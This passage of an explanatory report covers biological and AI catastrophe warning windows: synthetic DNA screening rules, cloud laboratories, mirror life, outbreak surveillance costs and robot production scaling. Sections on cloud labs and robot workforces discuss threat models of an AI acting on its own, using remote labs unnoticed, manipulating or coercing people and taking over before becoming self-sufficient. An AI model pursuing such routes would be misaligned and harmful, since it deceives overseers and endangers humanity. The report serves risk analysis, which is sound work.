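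NIST will also set the timelines and procedures for reporting. Until it does, nobody can say how long a flagged order will take to reach an investigator, or what the investigator will do next. NIST's duties depend on available funding, and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told *Science* that the agency has a great deal to do in a short time and no certainty about the money, according to a Chinese-language report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). He still considers the move from voluntary to verified checks real progress.

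### What Congress might add

A future president could revise or drop the policy, as happened to the order behind the 2024 framework. The signatories of the June letter want Congress to make screening compulsory for everyone. They include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, executives of companies that make DNA, and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about claims made for AI. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), a biotechnology magazine's reprint of the letter, names the FAI and the Institute for Progress as the main organisers.

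The letter's argument helps explain the breadth of the list. It calls the evidence on present-day biological threats from AI "genuinely mixed" and says the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI, so someone who thinks AI adds nothing to the danger can still want suppliers to know who is buying from them.

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced their bill, S. 3741, in January 2026. It covers every company that sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the equipment to make it, to people in the United States, however the buyer is funded. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years. Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals. Courts could impose damages of up to $500,000 on an individual and $750,000 on an organisation.

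To limit the burden, the bill would let suppliers offer faster review to established institutions and would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised it partly because many leading American biotechnology firms already meet the standards it would set. Complying would therefore cost those firms little, and most of the benefit would have to come from firms that don't yet meet the standards.

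A companion House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August 2026 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. A narrower bill on NIST's screening standards, H.R. 3029, has got further, reaching the Senate in July 2026 according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. NTI wants the two broader bills merged and passed early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bills the present Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Even if the next Congress acted quickly, a one-year deadline for the rules would mean that binding requirements for private buyers wouldn't arrive until 2028.

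### Who falls outside the checks

The obvious gap in the November policy is that it does not cover buyers without federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026) estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Supporters reply that a company serving both kinds of customer may find it simpler to screen all of them. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who welcomes the policy, hopes that suppliers will do this. But nothing requires them to, and as NTI points out, a company with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening when its competitors don't.

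The gap in screening is larger in other countries. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) uses a map of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide and reports that public information shows screening at only a small fraction of them. Some of the rest may screen without saying so. But in many countries, no national policy requires or recommends screening, because governments haven't yet taken up the subject.

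Mehta and Hopkins think the size of the American market will lead some foreign suppliers to follow US rules. US buyers account for roughly 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and a foreign supplier that wants their business has to meet American requirements. On this argument, US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. China has no national screening policy, but some of its largest suppliers, including BGI, already belong to the IGSC and say they screen.

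Half of all orders would account for half of the danger only if dangerous customers were spread across suppliers in the same way as everyone else, and there is no particular reason to think they are. Market pressure also works best on companies that want American customers. It probably makes the average order safer, but it is much less clear how much it helps with warning of a deliberate attack.

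The policy also covers only newly sold synthesis machines. For machines that laboratories already own, it merely encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins who raised this point with *Science*, considers screening necessary but only one measure among many. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks.

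Supporters of screening have been fairly open about its limits. Monrad and colleagues hope that by 2030 more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or synthesis machines will screen both orders and customers, and that 90% of providers will correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the second figure refers to companies that screen, meeting both targets would mean that about 72% of companies (0.8 × 0.9) screen orders well. The share of orders screened well would probably be higher, because large companies are more likely to screen. Monrad and colleagues also say that advances in biotechnology and AI have already forced them to change their strategy, and that they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being robust enough.

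So if no supplier had flagged an order, that would be weak evidence that nothing is happening. A flagged order is more informative, but most will have innocent explanations, and the authorities will have to decide how many justify a visit.

### Britain and the European Union

The British government published guidance for suppliers and users in October 2024. It is voluntary and contains nothing as forceful as the American threat to withdraw funding, but in some details it asks for more than the American framework of the same year. According to Carter and colleagues, it includes checks of government-issued identity documents for orders of sequences of concern, which the American text did not mention, and it extends screening to some of the specialised chemicals that synthesis machines use.

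The European Commission went further in December 2025, when it proposed a law covering every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5% of annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expected adoption in 2027. If the proposal survives in that form, suppliers would have to screen orders from privately funded laboratories in Europe, while screening such orders in the United States would still be voluntary.

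Differences between countries' rules may shrink in practice, because suppliers sell across borders and would prefer one set of checks to several, and the ISO standard gives regulators something to agree on. Sharing suspicions about customers would be harder. A customer who worries a supplier in one country may already have worried another elsewhere, but Mehta and Hopkins note that mistrust between the United States and China can prevent the two from sharing such information.

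### Machines on the bench and laboratories in the cloud

A *benchtop synthesiser* makes DNA or RNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no outside supplier can check each sequence or withhold the order. For this reason, earlier guidance from the US health department, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommended that manufacturers verify who buys the machines and have sequences checked before synthesis begins.

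The November policy builds screening into the equipment. A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, and limited offline use must meet conditions that NIST has verified. If that works, the check moves from the warehouse to the laboratory bench and keeps its main advantage, that it comes before the material exists. It may also produce a signal sooner, since the request goes to the screener when the user submits the job.

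The weak point at the moment is a shortage of people. Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop machines necessary for their 2030 goals, but as far as they can tell, nobody is working full-time on securing them.

*Cloud laboratories* carry out experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet, often using robots for much of the handling. Their operators could provide warning because they can see the laboratory work itself. A DNA supplier knows what it shipped but can only ask what it is for, while a cloud laboratory could compare the stated purpose with the experiments the customer requests, in the order they arrive.

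Commercial laboratories that accept remote instructions also matter for scenarios in which an AI acts on its own. An AI without a body would need people or robots to do the physical work, and these laboratories are one place it might look for them. Like Karnofsky's property sellers and power companies, a laboratory's operator would then see only part of the project and a contract that looked ordinary. Automation may also speed up the experiments, leaving the operator less time to become suspicious.

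The 2024 framework named cloud laboratories, university core facilities and contract research organisations among the providers with screening duties, but checks on synthetic DNA cover only part of what they do. Carter and colleagues observe that specialist contract laboratories learn a lot about their customers through normal business, such as negotiating a contract. A highly automated service with many customers may not have these conversations unless it is required to. Sentinel Bio has started a programme on contract and automated laboratories, and a co-founder of Emerald Cloud Lab signed the June letter, so there is some interest on both sides. Detailed rules on what operators should watch for and whom they should tell are much less developed than those for DNA suppliers.

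### Mirror life

The longest warning in biology so far is about *mirror life*, which doesn't exist. Many molecules in living things could in principle come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of DNA and the same form of the building blocks of proteins, and a mirror organism would be made from the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that mirror bacteria could endanger people, animals and plants. They judged that the ability to make such bacteria was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances.

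For mirror bacteria, the first visible signs come years before any suspicious order, because researchers apply for grants, publish intermediate results and describe their aims at conferences, all in public. The proposed oversight starts equally early. Unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not be so dangerous, the scientists want nobody to create mirror bacteria, and they want funders to say that they will not support research with that goal. They would not restrict work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines.

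Faster research could shorten the ten-year window, though it seems far longer than any warning a supplier's check could provide. Much of the decade is for solving scientific problems, which takes thinking as well as laboratory work, so it isn't fixed like the time concrete takes to set. The estimate also dates from 2024, before the past year's large advances in AI. "At least a decade" from its publication means the end of 2034 at the earliest, and anyone relying on that date would need to keep asking the people who made the estimate whether they still believe it.

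This visibility also depends on habits that could change. Outsiders can follow the research because scientists publish to get credit and funding. If funders refuse to pay for the final steps, most researchers will presumably stop. Anyone who carried on would have much less reason to publish, and the warning would again depend on suppliers, laboratory staff and the records they keep. Endy and Esvelt, who both commented on the American screening policy, were among the 38 scientists who asked funders to act on mirror life while the work was still in the open, without waiting for a suspicious customer.

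## How soon would an engineered outbreak be noticed?

If nobody catches the work while it is still in a laboratory, doctors, sewage laboratories and airport testers have the next chance to notice. The last biological detection window runs from the first infections until nobody can contain the spread. People are already falling ill when it opens, but outsiders no longer need to know who ordered what, because the evidence is in hospitals and sewers and grows every day.

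### What a day is worth

An early outbreak grows by multiplication. If infections double every few days, the time they take to grow from one number to another is

time = doubling time × log₂(later number ÷ earlier number).

Suppose a new disease has infected 100 people in a city of 10 million, and the number infected doubles every four days. One monitoring system raises the alarm at 10,000 infections (0.1% of the city) and a less sensitive one at 100,000 (1%). Growing from 100 to 10,000 infections takes about 6.6 doublings, or 27 days, and reaching 100,000 takes about 10 doublings, or 40 days. The more sensitive system therefore raises the alarm about 13 days earlier.

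With an alarm thirteen days earlier, responders start with a tenth as many cases. If each infected person has ten recent contacts, tracing teams have 100,000 people to find instead of a million. If the city could contain an outbreak of up to 20,000 infections, the first alarm would come one doubling, or four days, before the outbreak grew too large to contain, and the second would come about nine days after. Each day of delay adds 19% to the number of infections, which means 19 more people when 100 are infected and 19,000 more when 100,000 are.

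Real outbreaks grow less regularly than the one in this example. A small outbreak can die out by chance or grow suddenly after a single crowded event. People stay at home when they hear about an illness, travellers carry it to other cities, and growth slows as fewer people are left to infect. The example also leaves out reporting delays. If the more sensitive system takes a week longer to process its samples, its lead shrinks from 13 days to six.

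Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, derived a formula that includes this delay. For an outbreak that starts in a community the system covers,

infections at detection ≈ d × Rᵍ ÷ p.

Here *d* is the number of infected people the system must catch before it raises an alarm, and *p* is its chance of catching any one of them. *R* is the number of people each infected person goes on to infect, and *g* is the delay before a result, counted in rounds of infection. With made-up values of *d* = 3, *R* = 2, *g* = 2 and *p* = 5%, the alarm comes at 3 × 4 ÷ 0.05 = 240 infections. Testing twice as many people or getting the result one round of infection sooner would halve that to 120.

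### Clinics and hospitals

Doctors often discover outbreaks when they see unusually ill patients, or an unusually large number of patients, and order tests. The standard test, PCR, detects only the stretch of genetic material that the laboratory has chosen to look for. Collecting, checking and reporting hospital data adds to the delay, and takes Washington State's health department seven days, according to the National Academies' *Wastewater-based Disease Surveillance for Public Health Action* (2023).

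Liu and colleagues asked how much sooner a purpose-built system would have detected COVID-19 in Wuhan. They simulated the outbreak one infection at a time, with each infected person having some chance of being detected, and ran the simulation 100 times for each system. By an estimate that includes untested cases, the real outbreak was noticed after about 3,400 infections. Routinely testing severely ill emergency patients for the main families of dangerous viruses would have detected it at about 2,300, roughly three days earlier. Daily wastewater testing would have detected it at about 4,600, later than doctors did.

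The three-day difference is smaller than the model's average error. When the researchers checked the model against the first reported COVID-19 cases in the 50 US states, its dates were off by about a week on average, so the safest reading is that hospital monitoring of this kind would have changed little. The wastewater result also depends on the size of Wuhan's sewage catchments, which serve about 650,000 people each, because a few infections are hard to find in so much sewage. In catchments of fewer than 480,000 people, wastewater testing would have detected the outbreak before doctors did, and the median catchment worldwide serves 30,000.

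In modelling, a more ambitious hospital system performs far better. Sharma, Pannu and colleagues (2023), in *Threat Net*, proposed using *metagenomic sequencing*, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, to test patients in emergency departments. Because it doesn't look for particular pathogens, it can detect a disease nobody has seen before. They modelled a network of hospitals covering 30% of the US population and a new virus resembling the one that causes COVID-19. The network had a 95% chance of detecting the virus by the time 79 people in the country had caught it and 10 had gone to an emergency department. It would cost $400–800 million a year.

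The two hospital estimates, 2,300 infections and 79, differ almost thirtyfold, which is about 19 days of growth at a four-day doubling time. Both come from models of a COVID-like virus, so most of the difference presumably reflects assumptions about who gets tested, how many positive results trigger an alarm and how long results take.

### Sewage

Wastewater testing can detect infections in people who never see a doctor. PCR tests on wastewater are cheap, fast and sensitive, and they have given real warnings. In Houston, for example, laboratories found measles in wastewater before anyone had reported a patient (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Genomic Surveillance*). But each PCR test detects only the target it was designed for, so wastewater programmes mostly follow measles, influenza and other familiar diseases.

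Metagenomic sequencing removes that restriction, but nearly all the genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria, human cells and other organisms, so laboratories have to read an enormous number of fragments to find a few from a rare virus. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues matched 481 samples from four earlier studies with estimates of how many local people had each of 11 viruses. They estimated that in a week when 1% of a population catches the COVID-19 virus, between 0.4 and 240 of every billion fragments would come from that virus. The range comes from differences between the studies, probably in the sewers and in how laboratories prepared the samples.

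The team counted a virus as detected once sequencing had found 100 of its fragments, and estimated what that sequencing would cost. For a COVID-like virus, detection by the time 1% of residents had caught it would cost between $144,000 and $11.8 million per site per year. Detection at 0.01% would cost from $2 million to more than $1 billion. At the low end of both ranges, detecting the virus at 0.01% instead of 1% adds about $1.8 million a year. If infections double every four days, it also gives about 27 more days of warning, so each extra day costs roughly $70,000 per site per year.

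Laboratories can reduce the cost by using chemical probes to pull out viruses on a list before sequencing. In the two studies that tried this, the cost of the early alarm fell to between $69,000 and $287,000, but the saving applies only to the listed viruses.

Prices have also come down. Adalja and colleagues report that a Houston programme can run metagenomic tests for as little as $500 a sample. Testing 1,000 sites twice a week at that price would cost $52 million a year, or $52,000 per site. It is less clear how early such tests would catch a new virus. For a COVID-like virus, Grimm and colleagues' lowest cost estimate for untargeted sequencing was nearly three times the Houston figure, even with the late 1% alarm. For a virus like norovirus, which is far more plentiful in sewage, it was about the same as the Houston figure.

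Other modelling gives a more favourable result for environmental sampling. In *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026) found that it detected a COVID-like outbreak faster than symptom monitoring or wearable sensors in their main scenario. They were considering something like a deployed military force, which is much smaller than a Wuhan sewage catchment, so the two results may not conflict. They recommend a limited trial because nobody knows how well the sequencing would perform in practice.

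### Travellers

Testing at an airport can sample people from many countries in one place. Liu and colleagues found that this seldom led to earlier detection, but they modelled tests on individual passengers with symptoms, and few people fly while ill. An essay from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes sequencing nasal swabs from travellers at 20 US airports, with results in under a day. Simulations in the essay suggest that this would detect a new respiratory disease before 0.015% of air travellers had caught it. Sequencing wastewater from aircraft at six airports would take up to two days and detect a disease before 0.04% of travellers had caught it.

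These percentages are well below 1% of a city, but they describe a different population. If an outbreak began in one foreign city, 0.015% of all travellers could correspond to a much larger share of that city's residents. The American alarm might therefore come very late for the country where the disease started, though it could still be early for other countries.

The table sets the main estimates side by side. All of them come from models, apart from the first row.

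| Approach | Infections at the alarm | Yearly cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened in Wuhan | About 3,400 | – | Liu and colleagues |
| Testing emergency patients for known virus families, Wuhan | About 2,300 | Not given | Liu and colleagues |
| Daily wastewater testing for known virus families, Wuhan | About 4,600 | Not given | Liu and colleagues |
| Sequencing emergency patients, 30% of US population | 79 | $400–800 million | Sharma and colleagues |
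| Sequencing wastewater for a COVID-like virus, late alarm | 1% of residents | $144,000–$11.8 million per site | Grimm and colleagues |
| Sequencing wastewater for a COVID-like virus, early alarm | 0.01% of residents | $2 million to over $1 billion per site | Grimm and colleagues |
| Sequencing swabs at 20 US airports | Under 0.015% of air travellers | $44 million | IFP |
| Sequencing aircraft wastewater at six airports | Under 0.04% of travellers | $10 million | IFP |

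The researchers based these figures on natural viruses, mostly the COVID-19 virus, because those are the ones with data. None of the figures comes from an engineered outbreak.

### What is running in 2026

The largest public collection of untargeted wastewater sequencing comes from CASPER, a network of American laboratories. One of its main partners is SecureBio Detection, a non-profit known until this year as the Nucleic Acid Observatory. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites in nine states. The sites serve 13 million people, about 4% of the US population.

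CASPER can be very sensitive. SecureBio (2026) reports that the network picked up a single case of measles in a catchment of more than a million people, and that by March it had detected measles 21 times. SecureBio doesn't know how many cases the network missed. Measles is also easier to recognise from a handful of fragments because its sequence is already known.

Speed is a bigger problem. The network's fastest warning so far took seven days, from a sample on 9 March to a call to local health officials on 16 March. SecureBio thinks it could cut this to five days, and eventually to three with a lot more money. If a site takes samples weekly, an infection that first shows up just after one collection can also be missed for up to a week until the next. Together, these delays can reach 14 days. An outbreak that doubles every four days grows about elevenfold in that time, which would cancel the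 whole advantage of the more sensitive system in the city example.

Somebody also has to decide which odd results matter. In November 2025 CASPER found a mumps virus downstream of an international airport. The virus did not match the strains circulating in the United States but exactly matched a vaccine strain used in other countries, so the most likely source was a recently vaccinated traveller. SecureBio now gives flagged fragments to leading AI models, which handle the clear-cut cases and have cut human review by about 80%. The group also runs a swabbing programme in Boston, with more than 16,000 swabs by March, because some respiratory viruses leave very little trace in sewage.

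The US government's programmes are much larger but look mostly for known diseases. The CDC (2026), the national public health agency, has taken nasal samples from more than a million arriving air travellers since 2021 and analysed over 2,600 samples of aircraft wastewater. It posted the first two sequences of a new influenza variant seven days before anyone else published one. According to *US Air Travel Biosurveillance Program Surpasses 1 Million Participants* (2026), the CDC's laboratories usually begin with a PCR test on pooled swabs, then test individual samples from the positive pools and sequence the important ones. The first step would miss a disease that has no PCR test.

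From 2020 to 2025 the CDC spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance, mostly of wastewater, and reached about 1,500 sites covering 45% of the population. Adalja and colleagues put 2026 spending at $155 million and the administration's request for 2027 at $70 million. The administration has also promised a "Biothreat Radar" to detect new threats, but people inside and outside the agency said it did not seem to exist yet, according to NOTUS's *RFK Jr. Touted a CDC Biosurveillance Program That Doesn’t Appear to Exist*.

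Britain has focused more on testing patients. Its health security agency runs mSCAPE, which gathers metagenomic results from hospitals so that analysts can look for unusual infections across the country. The government said in 2024 that it wanted to extend rapid sequencing for severe respiratory infections from a London pilot to as many as 30 hospital sites. This approach is closer to Threat Net than to CASPER, and it has a practical advantage because the test helps doctors treat the patient even when there is no outbreak.

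American advisers want more permanent support for monitoring than yearly budgets provide. *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 assessment from Harvard's Belfer Center, starts from the position that prevention alone will not remove the danger. It recommends that Congress write coverage levels and detection times into law, and create a trust fund to pay for monitoring over several years and release emergency money automatically. No American programme now has a legal deadline for detection, which would resemble the timeliness goals of nuclear inspectors. Adalja and colleagues also recommend explicit time targets for getting from sample to result and from result to action.

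### The first weeks of COVID-19

COVID-19 is the best-documented recent test of this window. The main dates are well established:

- early December 2019: the first patients whom doctors later confirmed fall ill in Wuhan;
- 31 December: the city's health authorities announce a cluster of unexplained pneumonia;
- 11 January 2020: Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence;
- 13 January: Thailand confirms the first case outside China;
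- 20 January: Chinese officials say publicly that the virus spreads between people;
- 23 January: Wuhan goes into lockdown;
- 30 January: the World Health Organization declares an international emergency.

Doctors took about four weeks to notice the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, and the authorities took another 23 days to lock down the city. An outbreak that doubles every four days grows more than fiftyfold in 23 days. Better hospital monitoring might have saved three days, which is little compared with the 23-day delay, and Liu and colleagues concluded that early detection systems would not have changed the course of the pandemic.

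Much of the time was lost after the discovery. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that delays in warning others and in releasing the genetic sequence led to deaths and held up detection, containment and vaccine work elsewhere. It cites an Associated Press investigation into six days in January when officials did not warn the public of a likely pandemic. That delay alone was twice as long as the time the hospital system would have saved.

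On the more optimistic estimate, something like Threat Net would have found the virus at 79 infections instead of 3,400. If infections were doubling every four days, that would have been about 22 days earlier, around 9 December. If officials had then taken the same 23 days to act, the lockdown would have begun around New Year, at roughly 3,400 infections.

It is hard to say whether they would have acted that fast. On 9 December they would have known of a new virus and perhaps ten patients in emergency departments, but very little about how dangerous the virus was. A government that shuts down a city of 11 million people on that evidence will sometimes do so unnecessarily. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) warns of both paralysis, when there are no agreed rules for acting on the data, and overreaction, when false alarms use up resources and trust.

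### What can start before a vaccine

After COVID-19, the G7 governments backed the *100 Days Mission*, a plan to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. That would be much faster than the response to COVID-19. On 2 December 2020, 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published, Britain authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine to succeed in a large trial, and most people then waited months for a dose.

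Still, at the pace of the city example, infections would double 25 times in the 100 days before a vaccine arrives, turning 100 infections into more than 3 billion if nothing slowed them. No realistic gain in detection would let a vaccine contain the outbreak on its own, so other measures have to slow it first. Suppose that from the day of the alarm, isolation and protective equipment stretch the doubling time from four days to 20. Infections would then grow 32-fold over the next 100 days. A city alerted at 10,000 infections would have had 320,000 by the time the vaccine arrives, while one alerted at 100,000 would be heading for 3.2 million, about a third of its people. The 13 days of warning would prevent almost 3 million infections, provided that these measures begin on the day of the alarm.

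Isolation can begin that quickly because it needs no new product. Tests would take a little longer. Another IFP essay proposes preparing so that health workers could have 10,000 rapid tests, which give a result in a minute, within ten days of detecting an outbreak. The outbreak would double two and a half times in those ten days, growing almost sixfold, but officials could then isolate infected people instead of closing everything.

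Good masks and clean air can also protect people before anyone has identified the disease. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) examines such protection as a way for civilians to prepare. The Belfer Center recommends investing in the capacity to supply protective equipment quickly, and in prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause harm. But equipment that isn't already in stock takes time to make and deliver. A hospital can hand out stored respirators on the morning of the alarm, but if it has to order them, it must wait for factories and freight while hospitals around the world order them too, as many did in the spring of 2020.

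## How long would it take to build a robot workforce?

An AI that wiped out humanity today would soon lose its own electricity. For this reason, RAND's researchers made it a condition of extinction that the AI can manage without human maintenance. Until machines can run the power stations, mines and chip plants, an AI needs many people alive and working to keep itself running. How long that protects people depends on how fast someone can build enough machines to replace those workers.

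### When could AI do without people?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, has tried to define when this protection would end. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls AI systems *self-sufficient* if they could keep themselves running and go on multiplying indefinitely after every human died at once. They would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings, and eventually to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, etch chips and build new data centres. Cotra thinks such an AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not within ten.

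An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also end itself. In the same post, first published in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns that AI systems might take over the world before then, while still relying on people for key physical tasks. The systems might also manipulate or coerce people into building what the systems lack.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, expects AI self-sufficiency to take far longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, he gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His middle estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

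Part of the disagreement is about whether software or hardware is holding back today's humanoid robots. Companies already make them by the thousand, and Cotra thinks they do little useful work mainly because their control software is poor. If so, better AI would make the existing designs useful. Lee thinks good enough hardware is a long way off too. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out won't pay for itself. Even once someone builds a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots.

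Lee's favourite evidence is the slow spread of Starship's small delivery robots. Six years before the conversation, Lee saw them delivering lunches at a university and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though the hardware needed no breakthrough. Lee blames some mixture of repairs, human labour and thin profit margins. This is good evidence about ordinary markets, but weaker evidence about robots that could replace most manual workers, because the profits from those would be much larger.

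Lee and Cotra also disagree about how hard it would be for AI to acquire knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines everyone in the chip industry vanishing, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the plants running again. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on these jobs by then, because automating them is profitable, or that AI will learn well enough to figure them out by trial and error.

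The number of robots an AI needs depends on how many people it can still rely on. Cotra finds it plausible that an AI population could one day get by with millions of robots and only a few thousand people doing the odd jobs the robots can't. Lee thinks it would take far more people, because those jobs are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. If Cotra is right, AI's dependence on people would protect them less even before AI became fully self-sufficient, since a few thousand people is a small enough group for an AI to coerce or recruit.

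In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI to automate its own research first. After that, running the mines, power plants and chip factories would mainly require installing AI in enough places and manufacturing enough machines for it to operate. If that order is right, manufacturing is the slow step.

### What factories make now

The most detailed public estimate of how fast robot production could grow comes from the research institute Epoch AI. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) assumes that robots suddenly become very useful, but that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers still run the whole expansion. It mostly leaves out robots that build other robots, and it doesn't model a superintelligent AI directing the work.

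| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | About 16 million | 33 months |

The humanoid trend is the most dramatic and the least reliable. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. If the trend continued, the world would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but Denain and Rivière consider this figure much more speculative than their projections for other robots. They trust the quadruped trend more because customers use those machines for inspection and security.

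So far the humanoid trend has roughly held. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that the firm counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, as many as in the whole of 2025. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, and output will have doubled about every seven months.

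### What a rush would look like

Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work and demand for them surged. They look for past cases in which a shock forced manufacturers to make far more of a complicated product.

| Case | Yearly growth before the shock | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
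| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold |

In the cases Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Quadruped output now grows about 2.3-fold a year. A similar shock would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold, so output would double every five to seven months (Denain and Rivière give five to eight). Output of drones, wheeled robots and robotic arms would double every 10 to 16 months.

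Building a robot workforce could take more or less time than wartime history suggests. A machine that replaces human labour might attract far more money than tanks did. But wartime governments could order car companies to change products, and even then the American synthetic rubber industry took four years to grow from almost nothing.

### Buildings and gears

Growth can't speed up much until new factories open. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money isn't a constraint, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant is quicker there, at six to ten months. Ford converted a large plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

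Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people would have to build the plants, and between 40,000 and 120,000 would have to work in them. The floor space estimate is based on one American factory, RoboFab, and assumes it can reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. It currently makes between 150 and 500. The assumption is reasonable because car plants achieve a similar density of production, but if the new plants started as slowly as RoboFab, many more would be needed.

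The tightest constraint is a type of gear. A motor spins fast with little force, and a *reducer* trades some of that speed for the force needed to lift a limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision reducers. Factories worldwide make about 3 million a year of one type, the planetary gearbox, and the simple humanoid in Epoch's calculation uses six, so the ceiling is

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year,

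even if every other customer goes without. A second type, common in elbows, gives the same ceiling. Screws, torque sensors and position sensors would start to run short somewhere above a million humanoids a year, and servo motors at about 4.5 million. Cameras, batteries and wiring would hardly be affected.

Suppliers can raise this limit by making more reducers. The parts must be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre, but making them doesn't require clean rooms, as chipmaking does, and Chinese manufacturers are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 without any shock, and think a shock could raise it 10- to 30-fold. But robots with better hands would need more reducers, which would use up much of the increase. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and if the rest of the industry copied it,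 the number of reducers per robot could at least triple.

They combine their estimates for buildings and gears, and suppose that the shock comes at the end of 2027. Companies would then spend much of 2028 building capacity. By the end of 2030, a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year looks clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and anything above 15 million would need unusual luck. Quadrupeds could reach 8 to 15 million a year and drones 100 to 200 million, since drone makers can expand without purpose-built factories. The market research firm IDC (2026) forecasts about 510,000 humanoids in 2030, so even the low end of the achievable range is about three times an ordinary forecast.

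In AI 2027, factory zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. That is 12 million a year, above the range Epoch considers plausible for two years later, so the scenario depends on AI greatly speeding up construction.

### A conversion in progress

Tesla is now testing some of these estimates. In January 2026 it chose its plant in Fremont, California, to make its humanoid robot, Optimus, according to City of Fremont's *Fremont Tesla Factory Chosen as Location for Optimus Manufacturing Line* (2026). Dallas Express' *Tesla Shuts Down Model S/X Line* (2026) reports that the production lines Optimus was to replace made their last cars on 9 May. On 21 October, five and a half months later, Tesla announced that robot production had begun, which is slightly faster than Epoch's range for conversions.

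Tesla has started producing its Optimus humanoid robot, but increasing output is proving harder. 易 (2026) reports in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla designed the line to make a million robots a year but left the capacity figure blank in its quarterly results. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said it would take at least another year to reach 20,000 a week, which is about the rate the line was designed for. Each Optimus has about 10,000 parts, so the slowest supplier limits production, and the hands remain the hardest component to make. Tesla doesn't expect to deliver robots to other companies until late 2027. In *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Lambert (2026) lists durability and AI among the reasons.

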